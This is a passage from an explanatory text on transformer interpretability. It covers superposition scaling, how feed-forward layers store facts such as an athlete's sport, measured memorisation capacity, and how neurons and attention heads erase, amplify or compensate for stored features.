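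Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. To allow for the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, they fitted the formula

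L = C/m^α + constant

and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on size. Published results for Chinchilla, a model family from DeepMind, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlap measurement shows that the token directions are well spread out, but not that training arranged them carefully, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m. Some overlap is also unavoidable, since these models have tens of thousands of token vectors and at most several thousand dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles. The measurement concerns the model's output and doesn't test whether feed-forward layers compute more features than they have neurons.

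The exponent is more interesting because it connects superposition to a model's performance, but other mechanisms could produce a similar value. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many units do the same noisy task and their errors average out. This also makes loss fall as 1/m, though they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and they say they don't know how much of the improvement comes from the added depth.

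A more direct test would vary the amount of overlap in language models of the same width and compare their losses. In the toy model, stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width. For language models, Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, a design that keeps activations and weight vectors at length 1 and learns faster than a standard transformer. They suggest that nGPT may learn faster because it encourages superposition, but the rescaling could also speed up training in other ways.

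## How feed-forward layers store facts

When a language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the link between the name and the sport must come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Much research attributes such links to the feed-forward layers. Researchers know more about which layers supply a fact than about how the neurons in those layers retrieve it.

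### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as one entry in a memory. Its input vector is the key, which detects a pattern in the text. Its output vector is the value, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs. Leaving out biases, and writing kᵢ and vᵢ for the two vectors of neuron i, the layer outputs

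act(k₁ · r)v₁ + act(k₂ · r)v₂ + act(k₃ · r)v₃ + …

This is the feed-forward formula in different notation, so it holds for every such layer. But the claim that single entries correspond to recognisable associations needs evidence.

Geva and colleagues looked for text patterns that activate individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 feed-forward neurons and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students searched these passages for patterns that occurred at least three times. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as passages that end with "substitutes". In later layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. However, a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading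 about what it detects, as they were for a Pythia neuron that seemed to detect a German word fragment.

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by converting that output vector into token scores and taking the highest-scoring token. They compared this token with the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. Agreement then rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance but still low. Geva and colleagues suggest that the early layers may use a different code from the model's output, in which case this test would miss what those layers store.

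Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token matched none of its individual neurons' top tokens. A prediction therefore usually comes from many neurons together, so "one neuron per fact" is an inaccurate picture.

### From a name to a sport

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how facts reach the output in a 48-layer GPT-2 model and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent.

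They then converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into token scores. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, compared with 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 12 per cent in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings. The early feed-forward layers supplied most of this information. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in a prompt like the one about Beats Music, the model gathers facts about the subject before it processes the words that specify which fact to retrieve. In about 70 per cent of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the answer.

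Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, looked more closely at one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They gave the 32-layer model Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They chose athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent.

When the model processes "Michael Jordan", attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The result is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read "basketball". Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt and raise the score of the correct token.

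The Google DeepMind team checked this account by simplifying the model one part at a time. They built a linear readout from the weights of the layer 16 head and the output vectors for the three sports.

| Version of the model | Athletes classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Readout replaces everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| Readout applied after layer 6 | About 90% |
| Readout after layer 6, name only, attention output fixed from layer 2 | 85% |

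Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time, so five feed-forward layers that receive little more than a name do most of the lookup. The full model scores 100 per cent only because the researchers selected athletes it got right, possibly including some it guessed by luck.

Models may retrieve other facts differently. A study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that features for the ends of names mattered for "Michael Jordan" and "Babe Ruth" but not for "Serena Williams". The researchers suspected that the model linked tennis to "Serena" alone, which would not require combining two names. Where a model stores facts may also depend on its family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that facts are more concentrated in the attention layers of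 Qwen-type models.

### Why the lookup resisted explanation

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain how the neurons in layers 2 to 6 map an athlete's name to their sport. They first considered a design in which overlapping sets of neurons represent athletes, as such sets can represent word pairs. Each athlete's set would output all the model's stored facts about that person in a single step.

Google DeepMind's tests contradicted several predictions of this design. If every neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers would not depend on one another. But performance dropped when the researchers replaced what one layer passed to another with its average, especially for layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. But when the researchers suppressed the neurons one at a time and tested nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect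 on one fact barely predicted its effect on another, except for two facts that were both years.

A further test asked where the model combines the two names. For a neuron with average activation a, the researchers calculated

a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael, other surname) − a(other first name, Jordan) + a(other first name, other surname)

This value is zero if the neuron adds separate responses to the two names, and positive if it computes their AND. Comparing the value before and after the activation function distinguished neurons that computed the AND from neurons that received it from an earlier layer. In the median case, neurons that wrote directly to the layer 16 head computed only about 23 per cent of the combined signal, because earlier neurons had already computed much of it.

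The team's other hypothesis was that early layers give every full name its own vector, nearly unrelated to the others, which would let later neurons pick out any group of athletes. This resembles hashing in computing, which turns each input into a scrambled code. A neuron that reads only the sum of a first and last name cannot detect just Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, in the same way that one neuron cannot detect just "high school" and "middle class".

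The evidence for hashing was mixed. Most of the layers did break up the additive structure of the names. Pure hashing would make the sport unreadable until the lookup began, but a probe tested on new names was already right about 50 per cent of the time before layer 2. Its accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step at layer 5. The feed-forward layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones from layer 1 onwards, whereas pure hashing would treat both alike. A partial version of the hypothesis could still be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

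One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. Given a baseball player and another athlete, it was more active for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Fixing its activation at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its input and output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it partly amplified a baseball signal already in its input. When the researchers removed the directions related to that signal from its input, the neuron was still more active for the baseball player 83 per cent of the time, so it also detected baseball players in some other way. Outside the athlete prompts, it also responded to "External" in "External links".

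Nanda and colleagues concluded that the lookup may have little structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett played baseball, so the intermediate steps need not correspond to any concept. They also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and these were no easier to interpret. They recommended treating the early layers as a table that assigns a vector to each multi-word name, and studying how later layers use that vector.

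This approach is reasonable, but failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, and the study covered only 1,500 facts, so many different mechanisms could fit the data. With so few facts, the study also couldn't show that facts outnumber neurons, although the team expected the model to know more than 50,000 facts. Arora and colleagues later identified "Texas" neurons, but this doesn't explain how the weights associate Dallas with Texas.

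### Memorising examples as features

Researchers can observe memorisation directly in toy models. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) reused the model that compresses features into a few dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. They trained it on the same limited set of examples throughout, whereas earlier experiments had supplied endless new ones. Each example had 10,000 possible features, of which about ten were present, and was scaled to length 1. The hidden layer had only two dimensions.

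With few training examples, the feature directions looked scattered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network represented each example as a feature. Examples suit superposition very well because only one is ever present at a time. With T examples in two dimensions, each gets 2/T of a dimension, just as each feature in a pentagon gets two fifths.

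With many training examples, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. These features also occur in new examples, so the network could partly reconstruct inputs it had never seen. Between the two regimes, adding data first increased the error on new examples, then reduced it. This pattern, called double descent, also appears in much larger networks. Henighan and colleagues also found it with more than two hidden dimensions, including cases where a wider hidden layer did worse.

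Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn each replicated the main results, although Jermyn's networks needed 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with about 5,000 in the original experiments. Jermyn also found that networks with two hidden dimensions switched from memorising examples to learning general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Changing the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small, did not affect this threshold. In another of his experiments, one example appeared five times among 30,000, and the network memorised it alongside four general features, so the two kinds of storage can coexist.

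The researchers could not explain how the networks behaved when trained on between about 1,000 and 10,000 examples. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), some of them reported that this behaviour arose because training had not found the best solution. After trying many learning rates, they found that memorising the examples gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. The original networks that learned general features from 10,000 examples had therefore not reached the solution that best fitted their training data.

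When the data grew beyond roughly 1,000 examples, some examples shared features, so their vectors were no longer at right angles. The network then memorised clusters of similar examples instead of individual ones. Anthropic presented these findings as preliminary, and it is still unknown whether language models memorise text in the same way.

### Bits per parameter

With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions in the toy model could hold any number of memorised examples. With 1,000 examples, neighbouring corners of the polygon are only 0.36 degrees apart. The number of stored items therefore means little unless the precision is also given. For this reason, *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) considers the number of bits needed for each parameter as well as the number of parameters.

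Other researchers measure how much information trained weights hold. They usually train a model on random data, which has no general patterns that would help predict a particular sequence. If a sequence takes 700 bits to write down but only 100 with the help of the model's predictions, the model holds 600 bits about it. The total across all sequences rises as the training set grows, until the model is full. Dividing that maximum by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter.

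Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize*, used random sequences to estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) used random labels and got a much lower figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed.

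| Study | What the weights had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Uniform random data | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* | Random token sequences | At least 2.0, on Qwen2.5-1.5B |

The adapter study shows how much measured storage depends on the method. It counts a sequence as stored only if the model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, training on the largest dataset reduced the encoding length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits, because the adapter learned the overall statistics of random tokens. No training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the measured storage was zero. Longer training might have changed that, so the study treats its estimates as lower bounds.

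These figures do not give the number of features per neuron. If three sports are equally common, storing one athlete's sport takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A neuron in GPT-3 has 24,576 input and output weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about 49,000 bits. That is enough for the sports of about 31,000 athletes, ignoring the information needed to recognise their names. But the neuron has only one activation and writes along only one direction, so it could not produce the right sport for each athlete by itself.

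The number of features per neuron doesn't determine how many facts a layer stores. Random weights can make the AND of every pair of features readable, so a layer can have many features per neuron without having learned any facts. Conversely, a neuron that responds to one person could write that person's sport, team and nationality in a single output vector, and the model would then store several facts without any superposition among its neurons. The capacity measurements above cover whole models or adapters, so they don't show how much of the information is in feed-forward layers.

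### Designing a layer that stores facts

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build a fact-storing layer, rather than dissecting a trained model, and compare its size with the theoretical minimum. They represent each fact as a pair of vectors, a key such as the representation of "France" and a value such as that of "Paris", and the layer has to produce the right value for each key.

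If there are F keys and each may go with any of F values, choosing one value takes log₂ F bits, so choosing all F takes F log₂ F bits. A million facts need about 20 million bits, or 10 million parameters at 2 bits each. The same kind of counting argument limits how many arbitrary ANDs a layer can compute. A companion post, Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025), describes a design whose storage grows at this minimum rate for some sets of vectors. The design also works with the unevenly spread vectors found in real models, and transformers can learn to use the finished layer for recall.

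Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a simpler construction. Let φ(q) be the list of neuron activations for an input q. For each fact, the designer adds to W_out a matrix that links the activations for its key, φ(kᵢ), to its value, vᵢ. The layer's output is then

K(k₁, q)v₁ + K(k₂, q)v₂ + K(k₃, q)v₃ + …

where K(kᵢ, q) = φ(kᵢ) · φ(q) measures how similar the input is to a stored key. If q is the first key and the similarities are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.1v₃. This is closest to v₁ as long as the values are different enough. Under certain conditions, the number of parameters needed again matches the theoretical optimum.

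The formula resembles the one that Geva and colleagues used in 2020, but here each key is a whole pattern of activations, and every neuron can help store many facts. In their version, each key is one neuron's input vector, so a layer has as many keys as neurons. These constructions show that a feed-forward layer can store facts efficiently in superposition, but not that training produces the same design. The athlete study found several layers working together, while these constructions need only one.

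### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons" in BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They selected neurons by attribution, which estimates how strongly each activation influences the model's answer to a factual prompt. But a neuron may influence an answer without storing the fact, for example by strengthening whatever answer earlier layers have computed or by favouring common words over specific answers.

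In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that such neurons direct signals rather than store facts, at least in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. He studied all 3,072 neurons in that layer on 512,000 Wikipedia tokens and assigned specific roles to 27 of them. Seven of these are active on most tokens, especially when the next word is easy to predict. On average, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of the seven fired and lowered it by 0.020 when all of them did. Most of the other 20 promote common words such as "the" or suppress wrong candidates.

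Balogh then applied Dai's attribution method to 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt were among his 27, and several of the same neurons appeared for almost every prompt. If these neurons stored separate facts, they should have differed between prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer for 17 of the 20 prompts, by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons had apparently been pushing the model towards common words.

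He also tested whether the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons could supply facts by themselves. Their combined output placed the correct token in the top ten for only 18 of 160 prompts. The successes were mostly phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. The layer could still contribute usefully despite this low rank, because it could raise "Paris" more than other cities that were already likely while also raising thousands of irrelevant tokens.

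The knockout result is good evidence that attribution can identify neurons that work against the correct answer. The evidence for a routing system is weaker. Removing the neuron that best indicates which of the two modes the layer is in changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1 per cent. Balogh calls the scheme a description rather than a causal account. The attribution method selects influential neurons by design, so some overlap with his 27 was likely anyway. The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one kind of text.

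Balogh's experiments also provide little evidence about storage in earlier layers. He concludes that facts reach the last layer through attention, but attention may only be moving what earlier feed-forward layers wrote at the subject's position, as Geva and colleagues found in 2023. In Pythia 2.8B, the sport was already readable by layer 6 of 32, so a test of the final layer would have missed the lookup. Balogh accepts that middle layers can promote correct answers. He nevertheless suggests that ROME, a method for editing facts through feed-forward weights, changes routing instead of stored knowledge, although his experiments didn't test such edits.

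Editing a model is an unreliable way to locate facts. In a comment on *Fact Finding*, Nanda pointed out that a successful edit may leave the old fact in place and add a stronger signal that overrides it. If an edit changes the model's answer from one sport to another, the new answer alone doesn't show whether the edit replaced the stored association or overrode it.

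## How neurons and attention heads erase or amplify stored features

When an earlier layer's output is no longer useful, a later layer can cancel it by writing its negative, outweigh it by writing something larger, or leave it in the activations. According to the memory management proposal, some neurons and attention heads write the negative to free space for other features.

### Why a model might need to delete features

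Models may need to delete stored features because the residual stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already had a chance to write to the stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore compared its dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

Layers can avoid some interference by writing to different parts of the stream. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings, and the matrix that produces the final token scores, mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers.

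The ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the crowding, because a neuron takes up space only on tokens where it is active. If 10 per cent of neurons are active, the low end of what Geva and colleagues found in their 16-layer model, there are still ten active neurons per dimension. Interference depends on the number of active features, which can differ from the number of active neurons because several neurons can write the same feature.

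The 2021 evidence for deletion included neurons with opposed input and output vectors, as well as attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues. A head that attends only to the current token multiplies the residual stream r by a fixed matrix and adds the result to r. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is −1, the head adds the negative of whatever r contains in that direction, which deletes it. A head with 64 dimensions could clear up to 64 directions at once, whereas a neuron can clear only one.

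Elhage and colleagues cautioned that deletion might be conditional. For example, a neuron that cancels the prediction "bank" only in texts about fishing would have the right weights for deletion, but its function would be to choose the next word.

### Erasing one of two overlapping features

Suppose u and v are feature directions of length 1 that overlap by u · v = 0.2, and the stream is r = 3u + 2v. Because of interference, a reading along u gives 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4, and a reading along v gives 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. A ReLU neuron with w_in = u, w_out = −u and no bias has an activation of 3.4 and writes −3.4u. Ignoring normalisation, the stream becomes

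r = −0.4u + 2v

The reading along u is now −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so a later neuron that reads along u receives zero input. The reading along v falls from 2.6 to 1.92. This is closer to the correct value of 2 because the neuron has removed most of the interference, but slightly too low because the neuron subtracted 0.4u too much.

The same neuron also introduces an error when the feature it erases is absent. If r = 2v, the reading along u is 0.4, so the neuron writes −0.4u even though there is no u to erase. A bias of −0.4 prevents this, but then the neuron leaves some of u behind when u is present without v.

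| Stream before | Correct result | Left without a bias | Left with a bias of −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3u + 2v | 2v | 2v − 0.4u | 2v |
| 3u | 0 | 0 | 0.4u |
| 2v | 2v | 2v − 0.4u | 2v |

With only two features, setting w_in = (u − 0.2v)/0.96 solves the problem. This vector is at right angles to v, so the neuron reads exactly 3 whether v is present or not. This stops working when the other features point in enough directions to fill the whole space, because no input vector is at right angles to all of them. Superposition therefore makes perfect erasure impossible for a single linear reading, although the errors may be small. With overlaps of about 0.03, typical of random directions in 1,000 dimensions, ten other active features of strength 2 would cause an error of about 0.2 in a reading that should be 3.

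Exact deletion is possible when a value has its own dimensions. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for transformers that run the same block of layers repeatedly, where leftover values from one pass could interfere with the next. The construction stores values in reserved coordinates, in a format that normalisation doesn't change. A feed-forward layer reads those coordinates and adds their negative, which sets them to zero. For values in other formats, a later layer recomputes the original output from the same inputs and subtracts it. One construction divides whole numbers in seven layers, the last of which only clears intermediate results.

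The proof shows that feed-forward layers can delete stored features, but not that they learn to do so during training. It also assumes that each layer can pick out the coordinates it needs before normalisation, which standard transformers cannot do.

Some experimental designs have a built-in erase operation. For example, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with two streams, one of which serves as a scratchpad. Before writing to the scratchpad, a layer can remove whatever lies along a learned direction, and a gate sets how much it removes. If the learned direction is u and the gate is fully open, the operation would remove 3.4u from the stream in the example, just as the ReLU neuron does. Built-in erasure doesn't solve the problem of overlapping features.

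### Deleting, boosting and cleaning up

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later suggested three jobs that a neuron might do without computing a new feature. It could delete information that later layers don't need. It could boost an important signal, such as a token's position in the text, that would otherwise make up less and less of the growing residual stream. It could also clean up interference.

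A neuron with w_in = w_out = u boosts the feature along u. In the example it adds 3.4u, so the stream becomes 6.4u + 2v. The reading along u, including its error, doubles to 6.8. The reading along v rises from 2.6 to 3.28, even further from the correct value of 2, because boosting one feature increases its interference with others.

Cleaning up interference requires a neuron layer that removes small readings and keeps large ones, as error-correction layers do. Two neurons that both read along u can roughly do this. One subtracts the whole reading, and the other has a bias of −0.5 and adds back whatever exceeds 0.5. A false reading of 0.4 falls to 0, while a reading of 3.4 falls only to 2.9. The first neuron has the same weights as one that deletes u, and the second resembles one that boosts u, so a neuron's weights alone are not enough to determine whether it deletes a feature, boosts it,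 or helps clean up interference.

### A head whose output later heads remove

The most direct demonstration of erasure involves attention heads. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a component's output remained in the stream with the projection ratio

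PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

where b is the component's output and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that b is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. In the worked example, if an earlier component wrote b = 3u, the ratio is 3.4/3, or about 1.13, before the erasure and 0 afterwards. It starts above 1 because v also contributes to the reading along u.

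Janiak and colleagues ran 300 samples of training text through the model. For one head in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed a median of about 91 per cent of the first-layer head's output, and between 70 and 113 per cent in the middle half of cases.

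To test whether these six heads would write in that direction regardless of what the first head does, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the input that determines what the six heads write, but left it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after the third layer's attention, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the first head's output.

It is less clear that this erasure frees useful space. The researchers didn't identify any component that uses the first-layer head's output before the later heads remove it. Part of that output may not be information about the text. In one test, the model was given a sentence about an object in a cupboard, ending "either on the top or on the", and predicted "bottom". Direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's effect by converting its output into token scores, indicated that the first-layer head raised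 the score of "bottom" relative to "top". But the estimate did not change when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The same happened with three other prompts, whereas replacing the inputs of other influential heads greatly changed their estimated effects.

The head therefore seems to write roughly the same output along these directions for any text. Later layers could compensate for a constant output by adjusting their biases, so removing it might free little space. Janiak and colleagues also note that they studied only one head in one small model.

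Erasure can lead researchers to overestimate a head's effect if they study that head alone. In this example, the later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the two leading token scores, measured across 30 text samples.

### Opposed and aligned weights in larger models

Evidence from weights is less direct but covers many more neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compares the input and output vectors of neurons in two GPT-2 models and Pythia 160M. Almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had nearly opposite input and output vectors. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers. The researchers listed this among several results they didn't fully understand.

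Frequent activity is consistent with routine deletion, but the weights suggest that the neurons don't purely delete. The cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output vectors rarely exceeded about 0.8 in magnitude. Suppose a neuron's input vector has length 1, its reading is 1, and the similarity is −0.8. To reduce the reading to zero, the output vector needs a length of 1.25. The neuron then also writes a component of length 0.75 perpendicular to the direction it reads, so it adds something new as it deletes.

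It is also surprising that these neurons are in the early layers, where fewer components have written to the stream. They may remove parts of the token embeddings once the model has combined the tokens into words. Testing this would require tracking particular features through these layers, not just comparing weights.

Newer models show a different pattern. Many of them use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the activation of a gated neuron is

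a = Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r)

Swish resembles ReLU but is slightly negative for small negative inputs. If w_out points opposite to w_in, the neuron reduces whatever the stream contains along w_in, whether positive or negative, but only when the first factor is positive. Such a neuron is a natural way to delete information conditionally.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the similarity between w_in and w_out is above 0.5, and a depletion neuron if it is below −0.5. Either kind is conditional if w_gate is roughly at right angles to w_out.

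In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25 per cent of neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, and this share reached 50 per cent in some early-middle layers. More than 80 per cent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median similarity between a neuron's input weights (w_in) and output weights (w_out) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Depletion neurons were comparatively rare and appeared mostly in the last few layers, whereas in GPT-2, neurons with opposed weights appeared mostly in early layers.

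Amplification therefore looks much more common than erasure in gated models. But enrichment neurons probably also write something new, since the similarity between the directions they read and write was clearly below 1. For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could count as an enrichment neuron if the two directions overlap enough. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons help add related facts to the representation of a subject, as Geva and colleagues observed for "Iron Man". They based this on the layers where the neurons appear and left ablation experiments for later work.

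In a conditional neuron, w_gate and w_in may both detect the same feature, rather than w_gate detecting a separate condition. For example, if w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1), they are at right angles, but a feature in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to both. The neuron can then check for that feature twice, which makes it more selective. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that seemed to work this way.

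One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B shows how hard it is to infer a neuron's function from its weights. The direction it removes corresponds to the word "again". It was often strongly active at punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may have prevented the model from predicting the similar word "again". Elsewhere, its activity had no obvious connection to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that in these cases interference had pushed the residual stream towards the opposite of "again", and the neuron was correcting the error. At words such as "once", where "again" was a plausible next word, the negative part of the Swish activation function made the neuron strengthen "again".

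The same neuron may therefore suppress a word, clean up interference or boost a signal, depending on the context. Of these studies, only Gerstner and Schütze's describes a possible case of interference clean-up in a real model, and that case is a guess about one neuron. They chose their examples for ease of interpretation and present their accounts only as possible explanations.

### Reduced erasure and self-repair

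If a neuron erases another component's output, it should write less when that component is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how this changed later layers' effects on the score of the model's original top prediction.

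Late feed-forward layers often lowered that score. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer that had raised the score, the feed-forward layers lowered it less, and sometimes another attention layer raised it more than before. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The researchers suggested that the feed-forward layers might be performing memory management.

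Self-repair occurs when later components of a network compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use a simple example to explain how erasure can produce it. An early component adds x to a token's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a combined effect of 0.3x. If researchers remove the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The model appears to have repaired 0.7x of the damage because the later component has stopped erasing. This counts as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one, not if a third component causes both effects.

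Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text and traced much of the models' response to a few neurons. Each feed-forward layer in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons. When the researchers removed one late head on the tokens where it contributed most, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out.

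Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. This fits better with many neurons that each lower the scores of particular words than with a few that routinely clear the residual stream.

Self-repair can also happen without erasure, because the model normalises the final stream before computing token scores. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and normalisation then enlarges the remaining contributions. If they grow by 2 per cent, a token score of 15 rises by 0.3. On average, this effect replaced around 30 per cent of a head's contribution, although Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

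### Correcting a prediction

The self-repair experiments measure token scores, so they can't easily show whether a layer is clearing memory or adjusting a prediction. A late layer might lower a token's score because the token is wrong, or because earlier layers have raised its score too far.

Gurnee and colleagues found many suppression neurons in the final layers of GPT-2 Medium. Each lowers the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years or tokens containing an opening bracket. These neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to their group than when it didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly blocked wrong predictions. The researchers suggest that these neurons combine with others that raise the same scores to better estimate how likely the group is.

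Lowering the score of a correct token can improve predictions overall. Suppose earlier layers give a token a probability of 95 per cent in situations where it is correct only 80 per cent of the time. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the average loss is about 0.64. Reducing the probability to 80 per cent lowers the loss to 0.50. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the late feed-forward layers in their model make this kind of correction.

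Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader version of this idea, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the stream already contains a guess at the next token and that each layer reduces the error in that guess. A component should then do less if earlier components have already made the same correction. To test this, they fed a head's own output back into its input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as predicted, but other heads contributed more. They also note that some basic attention heads don't seem to show self-repair, so the hypothesis probably doesn't describe every component.

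No layers follow the last one, so erasing features there can't free space for later computation. Depletion neurons in the last layer are therefore more likely to adjust the output, for instance by removing leftover features that would distort the token scores. The early neurons in GPT-2 and the third-layer heads in the four-layer model are better candidates for freeing space, since later layers still have to use the residual stream.

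### Drowning out old features

A model can weaken old features without deleting them. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer. Over 48 layers, it grows about eightfold. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so a feature that keeps its original size appears about an eighth as strong by the end.

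The post's preferred explanation is that normalisation makes old features hard to cancel but easy to overshadow. Suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length. If the stream has length 10 and a component of 3.4 along u, an erasing neuron receives 0.34 and needs an output vector of −10u to write −3.4u. On another input, the stream might have the same component along u but length 20. The neuron then receives 0.17 and writes only −1.7u, leaving half the feature behind. Later layers can overshadow old features without this precision, simply by writing larger vectors.

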